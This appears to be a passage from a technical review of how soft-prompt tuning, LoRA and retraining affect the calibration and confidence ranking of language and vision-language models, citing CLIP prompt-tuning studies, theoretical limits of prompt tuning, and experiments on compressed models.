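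GrACE trains the new token's embedding together with LoRA updates, so the model isn't frozen. The trained parameters made up between 0.32% and 0.41% of the model's total in the question-answering tests. With Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, GrACE reached an AUROC of 81.0% and an ECE of 5.9%, compared with 79.4% and 15.7% for answer likelihood. On SciQ, a set of science questions, AUROC rose from 69.5% to 75.6% and ECE fell from 24.6% to 8.2%. Platt scaling alone lowered ECE on SciQ to 9.0%, so most of the calibration gain there, though not the better ranking, was available without changing the model.

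Zhang and colleagues kept LoRA in all their ablations, which remove or change one part of the method at a time. Without LoRA, the model's final internal vector would stay the same, and the new token's logit would be a weighted sum of that vector's entries, much like a linear probe. Soft tokens could change the vector without changing the weights, but Zhang and colleagues did not test soft tokens with the new token.

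Placing GrACE's confidence token before the answer lowered AUROC for Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA from 84.22% to 55.67%, which suggests that the question alone reveals little about whether the answer will be right. But Mrykhin and Malykh's soft tokens, read before the model had answered, beat an ordinary probe read after the answer in eight of nine cases. The models and training methods differ, so GrACE's early token may have failed because of a weakness in the token rather than a lack of information in the question.

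### Can an input vector reach the confidence signal?

In the Gemma 3 27B experiments described earlier, the model stored a confidence estimate at the line break after its answer, where later soft tokens could attend to it. Kumaran and colleagues traced how this estimate reached the stated confidence by blocking attention between chosen positions. With a short prompt, blocking attention from the final position to the line break changed the stated confidence in about 21% of cases, while blocking attention from the final position to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than a control did. The line break had collected information from the answer in earlier layers. Its internal vector explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, while measures based on token probabilities explained 10%.

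Other components of the model inflate confidence at the final position, just before it states a number. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, located them by replacing wrong answers with correct ones and tracking which components drove the change in confidence. Most were in the middle and late layers. Adjusting ten of them, without changing any weights, cut the ECE of Qwen2.5 3B on factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111.

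For Llama 3.2 3B, replacing the components' outputs with fixed averages cut ECE from 0.570 to 0.018 and gave a Brier score of 0.161. A gentler adjustment left ECE higher, at 0.063, but gave a better Brier score of 0.146. Replacing the outputs probably erased some of the differences in confidence between right and wrong answers. Soft tokens trained to lower confidence could also erase these differences.

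To improve ranking, soft tokens would have to connect a model's stated confidence to its internal information about accuracy, and the two can be largely separate. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained linear probes on the internal vectors of Qwen2.5 7B. The probes explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence, but the directions for accuracy and confidence were nearly perpendicular. The model therefore held information about its accuracy that was barely reflected in its stated confidence.

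Even a perfect connection can't supply information the model lacks. In the abstention study, Kumaran and colleagues trained probes on Gemma 3 27B's internal vectors from just before it answered. The probes predicted both stated confidence and the confidence computed from token probabilities, but separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59.

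## Can soft-prompt tuning itself make calibration worse?

Soft-prompt tuning can make calibration worse even though it leaves the weights unchanged, and the harm tends to be greatest on inputs unlike the training data. Most of the direct evidence comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. CLIP is nearly calibrated before tuning, so any harm is easy to see.

### How CLIP classifies an image

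CLIP has one encoder for images and another for text. Pre-training on about 400 million captioned images taught the encoders to give an image and its caption similar vectors. To sort photographs into classes, a developer writes a description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and encodes it. The logit for class c is then

z_c = 100 · cos(v, t_c),

where v is the image's vector and t_c is the vector of the class description. The model's confidence is the highest probability after the softmax.

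The factor of 100 makes confidence very sensitive to small movements of the vectors. If two classes have cosines of 0.25 and 0.24, their logits differ by 1 and the confidence is 0.73. If the first cosine rises to 0.27, the confidence is 0.95.

CoOp, a method from 2022, replaces the words "a photo of a" with soft tokens shared by all the classes:

p₁, …, pₖ, [class name].

Training minimises log loss on a few labelled images per class, typically 16, with both encoders frozen. Tuning the soft tokens therefore changes the class vectors but not the image vectors. A developer can use the tuned prompt for classes that were not in the training data by inserting their names. KgCoOp, a variant, adds a penalty for moving the class vectors away from those of the hand-written descriptions.

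### Trained classes and new classes

In *Understanding and Mitigating Miscalibration in Prompt Tuning for Vision-Language Models*, Wang, Li and Wei (2025) split the classes of 11 image datasets in half, tuned CLIP on one half and tested it on both. The table gives their averages in percent. DOR is their remedy, described below.

| Method | ECE, trained classes | ECE, new classes | Accuracy, trained classes | Accuracy, new classes |
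|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned CLIP | 3.58 | 4.61 | 69.5 | 74.3 |
| CoOp | 3.07 | 14.58 | 83.0 | 61.7 |
| KgCoOp | 5.82 | 4.48 | 82.3 | 72.2 |
| CoOp with DOR | 2.67 | 6.49 | 83.2 | 72.0 |

CoOp stayed calibrated on the classes it was trained on but became badly overconfident on new ones. KgCoOp stayed calibrated on new classes but became underconfident on trained ones.

Wang and colleagues explain both results by the distances between class vectors. Log loss pushes an image's vector and the vectors of the wrong classes apart. The image vectors can't move, so the class vectors spread out instead. The vectors of new classes spread out too, because all classes share the soft tokens. This widens the gap between the highest logit and the others, which raises confidence much as temperature scaling with a T below 1 would. Accuracy rises along with confidence on trained classes, but on new classes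 only confidence rises. KgCoOp's penalty prevents most of the spreading, so confidence on trained classes rises less than accuracy does.

This explanation seems incomplete for CoOp. Wang and colleagues describe accuracy on new classes as nearly unchanged, but in their averages it fell by 12.6 points, from 74.3% to 61.7%. The gap between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed ECE, so mean confidence on new classes was at least 69.7% before tuning (74.3 − 4.6) and at most 76.3% after it (61.7 + 14.6). Confidence therefore rose by at most 6.6 points, so at least 65% of the shift towards overconfidence came from CoOp getting more answers wrong.

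Their remedy, dynamic outlier regularisation (DOR), uses nouns from the dictionary database WordNet that are related to the trained classes but not among them. At each training step it samples some of these nouns and adds a penalty for changing their vectors:

loss = log loss + λ · (1 − average cosine between the tuned and original vectors of the nouns).

The trained classes can still move, while the rest of the vocabulary stays roughly in place. For CoOp, DOR cut ECE on new classes from 14.58 to 6.49 and restored most of the lost accuracy. In a separate comparison, related and random nouns gave similar ECE on new classes (7.09 and 7.33), while the names of the new classes themselves gave 4.34. Even with DOR, CoOp was less accurate and less well calibrated on new classes than untuned CLIP.

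Calibration can also get worse when the classes stay the same and only the images change. After CoOp tuning on all the classes of ImageNet, a large set of photographs, ECE on ImageNet fell from 1.86 to 1.10. But average ECE rose from 4.79 to 7.18 on four variants of the dataset, which include sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. DOR brought that average back down to 4.89.

### Tuning on one unlabelled image

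A poor choice of loss can damage calibration even without a split between trained and new classes. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) adapts the soft tokens to each test image separately, using no labels. It takes one gradient step that lowers the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With two classes, the entropy is

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

which is lowest when p is 0 or 1, whatever the true chance. The loss therefore rewards confidence without regard to correctness. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *C-TPT*, found that TPT raised the average accuracy of one version of CLIP on 11 datasets from 63.7% to 65.0%, and its ECE from 4.43% to 11.6%.

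A comparison of 80 hand-written prompts, made in search of a remedy, showed that prompts with similar accuracy could have very different calibration errors. *A-TPT* (Ahamed, Miriya Thanthrige and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from Caltech101, a set of pictures of everyday objects. The prompt "a [class]" had an accuracy of 83.2% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 5.66%, while "there are [class] objects" had an accuracy of 81.1% and an ECE of 9.25%.

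The better-calibrated prompts tended to spread the class vectors more widely. Yoon and colleagues measured the spread as the average distance of the N class vectors from their mean t̄:

dispersion = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖tᵢ − t̄‖.

Among prompts whose accuracy was within 3% of the best, the correlation between dispersion and ECE averaged −0.70 for one version of CLIP and −0.76 for another. C-TPT therefore subtracts 50 times the dispersion from TPT's loss. This cut ECE from 11.6% to 5.13% and kept accuracy at 64.8%. It also beat a temperature fitted on labelled ImageNet images in most cases. Still, untuned CLIP had the lowest ECE, at 4.43%, so C-TPT mostly reversed miscalibration that TPT had introduced.

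Later methods measure the spread differently, because two classes can be very close together even when the average distance is large. *O-TPT* (2025) pushes the class vectors towards right angles. This can't fully succeed on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, because a 512-dimensional space can hold only 512 mutually perpendicular vectors. *A-TPT* instead increases the smallest angles between classes.

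### Does spreading the classes help or harm?

Greater spread between class vectors went with better calibration in C-TPT but with overconfidence on new classes in CoOp. This is probably because the effect depends on whether the model was underconfident or overconfident to begin with. For two class vectors of length 1 at an angle θ, the difference between their logits can't exceed 200 · sin(θ/2). At one degree, no image can get a confidence above 0.85, so pushing the classes apart can correct underconfidence. At ten degrees, the limit is already practically 1, and spreading the classes further doesn't make high-confidence predictions more accurate.

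Ahamed, Ansaff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *M-PFT* with MaPLe, which trains soft tokens for both of CLIP's encoders. A penalty that only pushed the classes apart lowered ECE on trained classes from 3.29 to 2.49, but on new classes it raised ECE from 6.18 to 6.80 and lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. A penalty that only kept the class vectors near their original positions hardly changed ECE on trained classes (3.25) and lowered it to 4.28 on new ones. With both penalties, ECE was 2.80 on trained classes and 4.08 on new ones.

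C-TPT does not quite fit this account, because TPT had made the model overconfident and spreading the class vectors out still improved calibration. But Yoon and colleagues observed that TPT draws these vectors together, so their term may work by moving them back apart.

### Controlling margins and moments

Sharifdeen, Shamshad and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models*, try to correct both errors at once, underconfidence on trained classes and overconfidence on new ones. Their loss has three parts:

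loss = log loss + L_margin + 5 · L_moment.

The margin m of a training image is the logit of its true class minus the highest logit among the other classes, so it is negative when the model is wrong. For each batch of images,

L_margin = −0.1 · mean(m) + 0.01 · variance(m).

The first term rewards large margins and the second rewards equal ones. Two images with margins of 1 and 9 have a mean of 5 and a variance of 16, so L_margin is −0.34. If both margins were 5, it would be −0.50.

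With this term added, the loss is no longer a proper scoring rule. Suppose that in a two-class task the more likely class is right 90% of the time. Log loss alone is lowest at a confidence of 0.9, but log loss plus L_margin is lowest at about 0.96. This increase in confidence can offset underconfidence on trained classes, but it doesn't prevent overconfidence on new ones.

The moment term is meant to provide that protection. It compares the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the tuned class vectors with those of the original vectors, μ₀ and Σ₀:

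L_moment = ‖μ − μ₀‖² + ‖Σ − Σ₀‖².

The covariance matrix measures how widely the vectors spread in each direction. Individual class vectors can still move as long as the group's centre and spread stay the same. For instance, swapping the vectors of "cat" and "dog" would leave L_moment at zero, and only the log loss would prevent it.

Sharifdeen and colleagues added the two terms to seven tuning methods, testing three of them on 11 datasets and four on 10. Average ECE fell in all 14 comparisons. Each cell gives the figure without the two terms, then with them.

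| Tuning method | ECE, trained classes | ECE, new classes |
|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 6.35, 2.93 | 12.45, 4.79 |
| MaPLe | 3.19, 2.78 | 5.76, 4.23 |
| KgCoOp | 6.02, 5.47 | 3.71, 3.33 |
| CoCoOp | 4.52, 4.08 | 5.55, 3.86 |
| ProDA | 4.02, 3.50 | 9.03, 3.42 |
| ProGrad | 5.15, 4.88 | 4.52, 3.70 |
| PromptSRC | 4.26, 3.04 | 4.57, 3.80 |

Untuned CLIP had an ECE of 3.58 on trained classes and 4.43 on new ones. With the extra terms, six of the seven methods had a lower ECE than untuned CLIP on new classes, and four did on trained classes. Tuning therefore doesn't have to harm calibration. Average accuracy mostly stayed within a point of the original, but it changed more on some individual datasets. On new classes of satellite images, for example, MaPLe's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 67.6%.

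Some of the gains are less impressive than they look. More than half of CoOp's improvement on trained classes came from one dataset of aircraft types, where ECE fell from 25.70 to 4.96. Temperature scaling did about as well for CoOp on trained classes, with an ECE of 2.96, but much worse on new classes, at 9.45. This comparison is inexact because CoOp was two points more accurate on trained classes with temperature scaling than without it. Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, so the two results must come from different training runs.

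The moment term seems to have produced the whole gain on new classes, at least for MaPLe. With the margin term alone, average ECE on new classes was 6.15, the same as for ordinary MaPLe on the same datasets. (Sharifdeen and colleagues report 5.09, but the ten results behind that figure average 6.15.) Adding the moment term lowered the average to 4.48. This agrees with the *M-PFT* experiment, in which keeping classes near their original positions improved calibration on new classes but pushing them apart did not.

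The method did not transfer well to SigLIP, another model that matches images with text. Ahamed and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with the original, tested it there with nine tuning methods. Average ECE on new classes barely changed, from 4.31 to 4.30, and ECE rose for five of the nine methods. Their own method reached 3.69, still worse than untuned SigLIP's 3.22. On CLIP, adding the margin and moment terms to a tuning method called MMRL raised ECE on new classes from 3.72 to 6.10.

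### An older test on a language model

Evidence from text models is thinner and older. *Preserving Pre-trained Features Helps Calibrate Fine-tuned Language Models* (He, Chen and Zhu, 2023) studied RoBERTa-base, a small model that fills in masked words and does not generate text. The model was fairly well calibrated at filling in masked words. After full fine-tuning to recognise paraphrases, its confidence rose to nearly 100% on unrelated Wikipedia text, where the paraphrase question made no sense.

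They suspected that fine-tuning was overwriting useful features, so they tested LoRA, prefix tuning and adapters (small trained modules inserted between the layers), which all keep the original weights frozen. For each task, they trained with each method on one dataset, then tested on a second dataset from a different source. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another, recognising paraphrases, and choosing a plausible continuation. Each cell gives ECE in percent on the first dataset, then on the second.

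| Training method | Inference (SNLI, MNLI) | Paraphrase (QQP, TwitterPPDB) | Continuation (SWAG, HellaSWAG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.21, 4.06 | 2.44, 10.09 | 1.38, 8.80 |
| Adapters | 1.32, 1.98 | 1.37, 9.84 | 3.25, 11.13 |
| LoRA | 1.28, 1.70 | 1.05, 8.55 | 5.12, 4.38 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.68, 1.53 | 1.46, 8.02 | 4.20, 5.76 |

Prefix tuning, the closest of these methods to soft prompts, was better calibrated than full fine-tuning on all three unfamiliar datasets. It was also better calibrated on two of the familiar datasets, but on SWAG its ECE was three times that of full fine-tuning. On the familiar datasets, it was 2.8 to 3.6 points less accurate than full fine-tuning.

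Freezing the weights may not be the best way to preserve what a model has learned. He et al. also updated all the weights while training the model to keep reproducing its original predictions for masked words. This gave ECEs of 1.20, 1.27 and 5.23 on the three unfamiliar datasets, all lower than with prefix tuning. How a model behaves on other inputs after training seems to matter more than whether its weights have changed.

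### What carries over to generative models

A soft prompt can change confidence on inputs it was not trained on. In CLIP, the soft tokens affect every class name that follows them, and in a generative model they affect every question. Developers should therefore test calibration on datasets the soft prompt was not trained on, which Zhong and colleagues did not do.

CoOp's overconfidence is especially relevant to soft prompts trained on correct answers. Next-token training raises the probability of those answers, as log loss does for the right classes in CLIP, and could make the model more confident on other questions without making it more accurate. Training on correctness labels carries less of this risk because each answer labeled wrong pushes confidence down. However, none of the CLIP studies tested that kind of training, and it could still fail on new kinds of questions, as Mrykhin and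 Malykh's learned rankings did.

Methods that spread out the class vectors depend on CLIP's design, in which soft tokens move the class vectors while the image's vector stays fixed. In a generative model, each vocabulary token has a fixed output vector, and the soft tokens change the internal vector that the model compares with it. The model therefore has no movable class vectors to spread out, and free-form answers have no fixed list of classes. The margin term could still work on multiple-choice questions, since it uses only logits, but the moment term would need a different target.

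The idea behind DOR and the moment term is easier to transfer. A developer could penalise changes in the model's output on questions unrelated to the training set, much as Siddiqui and colleagues penalised large departures from the original output. But these penalties worked for CLIP because the original model was nearly calibrated. A post-trained chat model is often overconfident before tuning, so penalising departures from its original output would preserve the error that the soft prompt is supposed to fix. If the base model is available, its confidence would probably be a better target.

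## What can changing the weights do that soft tokens cannot?

Changing the weights can give a model new operations, while soft tokens only supply new inputs to the operations it already has. In a one-layer transformer, soft tokens provably cannot produce some behaviour that fine-tuning can. Deep models are less restricted, but nobody has worked out by how much. Whether soft tokens can fix miscalibration depends on whether the frozen weights can make the needed correction to the model's confidence.

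### Two examples that no soft prompt can fit

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) constructs two training examples that a one-layer transformer cannot fit with a soft prompt of any length. Both inputs have two tokens and end with the same token, x₀, but the model must produce a different output at that last position for each input. The argument uses the mixing formula for attention, h′ = (1 − λ)h + λu, where h is the output without soft tokens, λ is the soft tokens' share of attention and u is their average value.

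1. In a one-layer model, the query at the last position depends only on x₀. Both examples therefore have the same query, which makes u the same vector in both. Only h and λ can differ.
2. After attention, the layer adds x₀ and applies a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Its weights are frozen, so h′ has to equal one particular vector in each example to give the right output. (In some networks a few vectors would do, and the argument still works.) Call these vectors g₁ and g₂.
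3. Wang and colleagues choose the first token of each input so that the two original attention outputs, h₁ and h₂, are perpendicular to each other and to both g₁ and g₂.
4. No single u can then turn h₁ into g₁ and h₂ into g₂.

For instance, let h₁ = (1, 0, 0), h₂ = (0, 1, 0), g₁ = (0, 0, 1) and g₂ = (0, 0, 2). In the first example, the first coordinate has to go from 1 to 0, so the first coordinate of u must be negative. In the second, it has to stay at 0, so the first coordinate of u must be 0. No u can satisfy both conditions, and adding soft tokens doesn't help because it only changes u and λ.

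Tuning the feed-forward network avoids the problem. The network receives two different vectors, and with enough hidden units it can learn to map them to any two outputs. Wang and colleagues confirmed this on three such datasets with ten-dimensional vectors. Lengthening the soft prompt stopped reducing the error after a certain point, while fine-tuning the feed-forward network brought the error almost to zero. A rank-2 LoRA update brought it below 10⁻¹⁰.

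The confidence question is similar, because the model always answers "yes" or "no" after the same final token. In a one-layer model, every case would produce the same query at that token, and soft tokens could only pull the attention output towards one fixed point. A deep model does not have this restriction, because from the second layer on, the vector at the final position also carries information about the question and answer. Extending the two-example construction to several layers is still an open problem.

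The same paper does contain one result for deep models. If a change in the input to any attention or feed-forward block always produces a smaller change in that block's output, then no soft prompt can make the model give exactly the same output for two different inputs. This matters little for calibration, where nearly equal outputs are good enough. The condition also limits the size of the soft tokens, and when the team trained ten of them on LLaMA 7B, their size kept growing until the loss levelled off.

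Another theorem shows that, for some sets of n examples, a one-layer model needs at least n soft tokens to fit them all. That means training at least n × d parameters, where d is the size of each token's vector. LoRA can also fit n examples with a number of parameters proportional to n × d, so the theorem doesn't show that LoRA needs fewer. Besides, a calibration prompt only has to learn an adjustment that works for most questions, not memorise its training set.

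### Can soft tokens change the attention pattern?

*When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) makes a broader argument. According to the mixing formula, soft tokens multiply the old attention output by 1 − λ and add a vector to it. Suppose a position gives 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another. If soft tokens take half of the attention, these shares fall to 30% and 15%, but the first word still gets twice as much as the second. Fine-tuning can change the matrices that produce the queries and keys, so it can reverse that order. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) summarises the conclusion that prefixes can bring out skills a model already has, but may fail on tasks that need new attention patterns.

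The ratio is certain to stay the same only in the first layer, where queries and keys come directly from the embeddings. The soft tokens change this layer's output, which the second layer uses to compute its own queries and keys, so the word that had twice as much attention in the first layer can have less than the other in the second.

Wang and colleagues looked for such changes in their work on PrefixMemory-Tuning. They trained prefixes on LLaMA 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 3B Instruct to recognise emotions in online comments. They then plotted the final layer's attention among the ordinary tokens, leaving out the prefix and rescaling the rest, and found that the pattern had changed substantially. They also compared internal vectors at layer 18 of the Qwen model before and after training, using a similarity score that is 1 when nothing relevant has changed. The score was 0.998 for LoRA, 0.824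 for a prefix of 32 positions, and 0.796 for a prefix of 64.

Prefix tuning therefore changed the model more than LoRA did, yet performed much worse. With one training example per class, LLaMA 2 sorted encyclopedia abstracts into 14 classes with 61.3% accuracy after prefix tuning and 90.1% after LoRA. Wang and colleagues conclude that an inability to change attention does not explain prefix tuning's weaker performance in large models.

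Their evidence is thin, but it is enough to show that the one-layer argument doesn't carry over unchanged. The attention plots cover only two inputs and one layer, and the similarity score measures internal vectors rather than attention itself. The prefixes also acted at every layer, whereas a soft prompt enters only at the input. Even if the attention pattern changes, the new pattern isn't necessarily useful. Petrov and colleagues' argument could still hold in a weaker form if soft tokens can disturb the attention in later layers but can't steer it to a chosen pattern.

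### Transformers built to be prompted

Some transformers have no such limits. Wang and colleagues, who gave the two-example construction, also prove that for any desired accuracy there is a transformer that can approximate any function in a broad class when given a suitable soft prompt. The class contains the functions on sequences of a given length whose output changes at most L times as fast as their input, for some fixed L.

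The proof constructs a transformer that works as a lookup table. Rounding every input and output to a grid leaves a finite number of possible functions, and the transformer's weights encode all of them. The soft prompt is the index that selects one.

A prompt must be very long to specify any possible function. Suppose the inputs and outputs are sequences of two tokens, each token is a vector of two numbers, and each number can take ten values. Each of the 10⁴ possible inputs can then map to any of 10⁴ outputs, so there are 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible functions. A soft token on the same grid has only 100 possible values, so the prompt needs 20,000 soft tokens to specify one function. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, the prompt would be too long for any computer to handle.

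Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) list several later results of this kind in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, including a universal construction with only seven layers and proofs that soft prompts can make a transformer memorise any finite dataset. They also prove that ordinary text prompts are weaker, because for some sets of questions no transformer can produce every possible set of answers through text prompts of manageable length.

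The universality theorems show that no limit on soft prompts applies to every transformer. They don't guarantee that a soft prompt can make Llama 3.1 8B do anything, because its weights were learned from text rather than designed as a table of functions.

### Coins and Bayesian conditioning

Genewein and colleagues offer an account of what soft prompts can do in a model that learned its weights from data. Pre-training covers sequences from many sources, or tasks. To predict the next token well, a model has to infer from the text so far which task it is dealing with. An ideal predictor does this by Bayes' rule:

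P(next token | text) = Σ P(next token | text, task) · P(task | text),

where the sum runs over the tasks. A prompt is extra text at the start. It changes the probabilities of the tasks, but it can't add a task that pre-training left out.

They tested this account by training small networks on sequences of 100 coin tosses. Each sequence came from a new coin whose chance of heads, θ, was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. After k heads in n tosses, the best prediction for the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). A prompt made of tosses adds to these counts. To prepare the predictor for a coin with θ = 0.2, one could prompt it with 1,000 tosses, 200 of them heads. It would then predict heads with probability 201/1,002, or about 0.2, and further tosses would barely change that.

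Now suppose that half of the sequences come from a coin with θ = 0.2 and half from one with θ = 0.8. After three heads in ten tosses, an ideal predictor for this mixture is almost certain that it has the first coin, and predicts heads with probability 0.202. After seven heads in ten, it predicts 0.798. The gap between the two predictions is 0.596. If the pre-trained predictor gets a prompt of n tosses with h heads, its predictions in the same two cases are

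(h + 4)/(n + 12) and (h + 8)/(n + 12).

The gap is 4/(n + 12), which is one third without a prompt and shrinks as the prompt gets longer, so no sequence of tosses can raise it to 0.596. Genewein and colleagues make the general point using the predictor's beliefs about θ. After h heads and t tails, the probability density of θ is proportional to θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ, which has a single peak, but representing the mixture requires two.

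The proof covers prompts made of tosses. Soft tokens can put a network into states that no sequence of tosses produces, so whether they have the same limit has to be tested. On the single coin, six soft tokens gave optimal predictions in both a one-layer transformer and an LSTM, an older kind of network, although none of the 64 possible sequences of six tosses did. On the two-coin mixture, soft tokens improved the predictions but did not make them optimal, even with 25 of them. Full fine-tuning reached the optimum in both networks, and LoRA reached it in the transformer, the only network the team tried it on.

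One result doesn't fit the Bayesian account. Soft tokens also made an untrained transformer, which had random weights and had learned no tasks, predict the two-coin mixture fairly well. Its predictions quickly got worse beyond 50 tosses, the length used to train the soft tokens. Soft tokens can evidently exploit a network's operations in ways that don't involve inferring a task, and the theory doesn't limit what they can achieve this way.

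The limit also depends on pre-training. If the network had been pre-trained on only two kinds of coin, a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails would leave both possibilities open, and it would handle the mixture well. For a language model, nobody knows the full range of tasks in the pre-training data. A soft prompt might draw on the data's many examples of people judging claims and expressing doubt. But calibrated confidence requires information about which questions this particular model gets wrong, and the data contain little of it.

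### Repair or adaptation?

Compressed models offer a practical test because compression damages a model in a known way. In *Compress, Then Prompt*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) first gave a written instruction to a LLaMA 7B model with 62.5% of its weights pruned. The instruction said that the model's weight matrix might contain errors and that the model should check them. Of the three answers they print, two improved and the third repeated the instruction.

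They then trained 100 soft tokens on quantised versions of the model with the ordinary next-token loss. The table gives the perplexity on two collections of text, Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. Perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss per token, so lower is better. They trained and tested each soft prompt on the same collection.

| Weights | Penn Treebank, no prompt | Penn Treebank, soft prompt | WikiText-2, no prompt | WikiText-2, soft prompt |
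|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 11.02 | 6.86 | 6.33 | 5.57 |
| 4-bit | 11.65 | 7.04 | 6.92 | 5.88 |
| 3-bit | 15.74 | 7.76 | 9.45 | 6.33 |
| 2-bit | 5,883 | 14.98 | 2,693 | 16.67 |

On Penn Treebank, the soft prompt cut the 3-bit model's perplexity from 15.74 to 7.76, well below the original model's 11.02. A soft prompt also cut the original model's perplexity, from 11.02 to 6.86. The original model had no damage to repair, so most of its gain must come from adapting to the style and format of the text. The 3-bit model's low perplexity therefore doesn't show that the prompt fully repaired it.

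Taking the logarithms of the perplexities roughly separates adaptation from repair. The 3-bit model's log loss fell by 0.71 and the full model's by 0.47. If a compressed model adapts as much as an intact one, about two thirds of the 3-bit model's gain was adaptation and one third was repair. The gap between their log losses shrank from 0.36 to 0.12, so the soft prompt repaired about 65% of the damage.

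The share due to adaptation varies with the damage and the text. At 4 bits, it was 94% on Penn Treebank and 79% on WikiText-2, but at 3 bits it fell to 32% on WikiText-2. Zhong and colleagues' calibration study used 4-bit models, where these figures leave only a small share for repair.

Xu and colleagues also tested soft prompts trained on C4, a large collection of web pages. On Penn Treebank, such a prompt cut the 3-bit model's perplexity to 10.81 and the 4-bit model's to 9.25. These gains can't come from learning Penn Treebank's style, because the prompt was trained on other text. Repair can't fully explain them either, since 9.25 is well below the intact model's 11.02. The comparison doesn't include the intact model with the C4 prompt, so we can't tell how much of the gain was repair.

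At 2 bits, each weight can take only four values, and without a prompt the model was useless, with a perplexity of 5,883 on Penn Treebank. A soft prompt of 100 vectors brought that down to 14.98, which is still more than twice the 6.86 that the intact model reached with a soft prompt. Probably no input could recover everything the model lost at 2 bits, but the experiment doesn't prove this, because a longer prompt might have done better. The 3-bit model's perplexity fell from 9.26 with 25 soft tokens to 7.76 with 100, with no sign of levelling off.

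### Forgotten or misplaced knowledge

Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, asked whether compression erases a model's knowledge or only makes it harder to reach. They reasoned that a model would need new weights to relearn erased knowledge, but only a better input to reach knowledge it still had. They therefore compared LoRA with soft prompts on compressed models, using 41 million tokens of general text for each method.

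One of their methods trains two soft prompts, of 50 and 100 tokens, and uses whichever receives more attention from the input. The table gives the accuracy of a 3-bit LLaMA 7B in percent. For LoRA and prefix tuning, it shows the version with the best overall average.

| Method | Trained parameters | World knowledge | Language | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.55 | 63.06 | 57.55 |
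| LoRA | 8.9 million | 50.75 | 64.00 | 58.06 |
| One soft prompt, 100 tokens | 0.4 million | 51.80 | 63.61 | 58.42 |
| Two soft prompts | 0.6 million | 52.18 | 63.92 | 58.79 |
| Prefix tuning | 3.1 million | 48.65 | 61.22 | 55.85 |

Soft prompts did slightly better than LoRA overall, mainly on world knowledge. Hoang and colleagues take this as strong support for the idea that knowledge was misplaced. But the differences are small, and they nearly vanished in other tests. With another model, OPT 6.7B, the averages were 52.16 for LoRA and 52.17 for two soft prompts, against 51.47 without tuning. With a LLaMA 7B that had half its weights pruned, LoRA was slightly ahead, at 57.63 to 57.53.

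These results are also weak evidence that compression misplaced knowledge rather than erasing it. The study didn't include a test of soft prompts on an uncompressed model, so the gain of about one point could come from adaptation to the test format. LoRA's small gain doesn't show that the knowledge was still there, because LoRA could restore only those erased facts that appeared in its training text, and general web text covers few of the facts in a trivia test.

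Lengthening the soft prompt kept lowering perplexity but didn't reliably raise accuracy, so Xu and colleagues' large drops in perplexity may overstate how much ability the models recovered. Soft prompts also moved the compressed model's attention further from the uncompressed model's than LoRA did, though both methods left the other internal activations about equally similar to the original. A soft prompt that improves a compressed model therefore doesn't necessarily restore the original computation.

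Khan and colleagues' work on Qwen3-0.6B gives a clearer example of misplaced knowledge. Averaging over different orders of the answer options restored nearly all the accuracy lost to 4-bit rounding, without any training, so the 4-bit weights must still have held most of the knowledge.

### Redirecting a confidence signal

Likewise, if a model computes a useful estimate of whether its answer is right but reports its confidence badly, a soft prompt may be able to correct the report. Gemma 3 27B is a good candidate because it stores such an estimate just after its answer. If the frozen weights compute no such estimate, soft tokens may not be able to help, while fine-tuning could teach the model to compute one from whatever relevant information it has.

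"Redirecting" a frozen model must include getting it to compute a better signal, not just passing on one it has already computed. Mrykhin and Malykh's soft tokens made a linear probe better at ranking answers. A probe can only use what is in the model's internal vectors, so the soft tokens must have made the frozen model produce more informative ones. The weights could already produce such vectors, but did not do so with ordinary input.

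The proven limits on soft tokens hinder calibration less than ranking. A model that is overconfident by a similar amount on every question needs a similar shift in confidence each time. Soft tokens can produce that shift even within the limit Petrov and colleagues describe, as they did in the toy attention head that reproduced Platt scaling. To separate a right answer from a wrong one that the model has so far treated alike, soft tokens must shift its confidence in each differently, and whether they can depends on what the frozen weights can compute.

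## How well does retraining for calibration work?

Retraining has cut a model's ECE from about 0.5 to between 0.03 and 0.04 on questions like those used in training. ECE usually falls on other kinds of question too, but in several studies it stays between 0.1 and 0.25. Unlike temperature scaling, retraining can also improve AUROC. A soft prompt has to match these results and beat some methods that need less compute and come close to them.

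### Learning from graded answers

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don’t Know*, asked how much of the model needs to change. They collected about 20,000 answers from LLaMA 2 and Mistral models, marked each one right or wrong, and trained three kinds of confidence estimator:

- a probe, here a small neural network that reads the frozen model's final internal vector
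- the same network, with LoRA updates to the model beneath it
- LoRA updates combined with a written question about whether the answer is correct, to which the model replies with a token for "yes" or "no".

They tested all three on MMLU, in both its standard multiple-choice form and an open-ended form. The probe beat untrained methods on multiple choice. On open-ended questions, good results required both LoRA and the written question. About 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as 20,000. The ECE figures include the effect of temperature scaling on held-out answers, so they don't measure the effect of LoRA alone.

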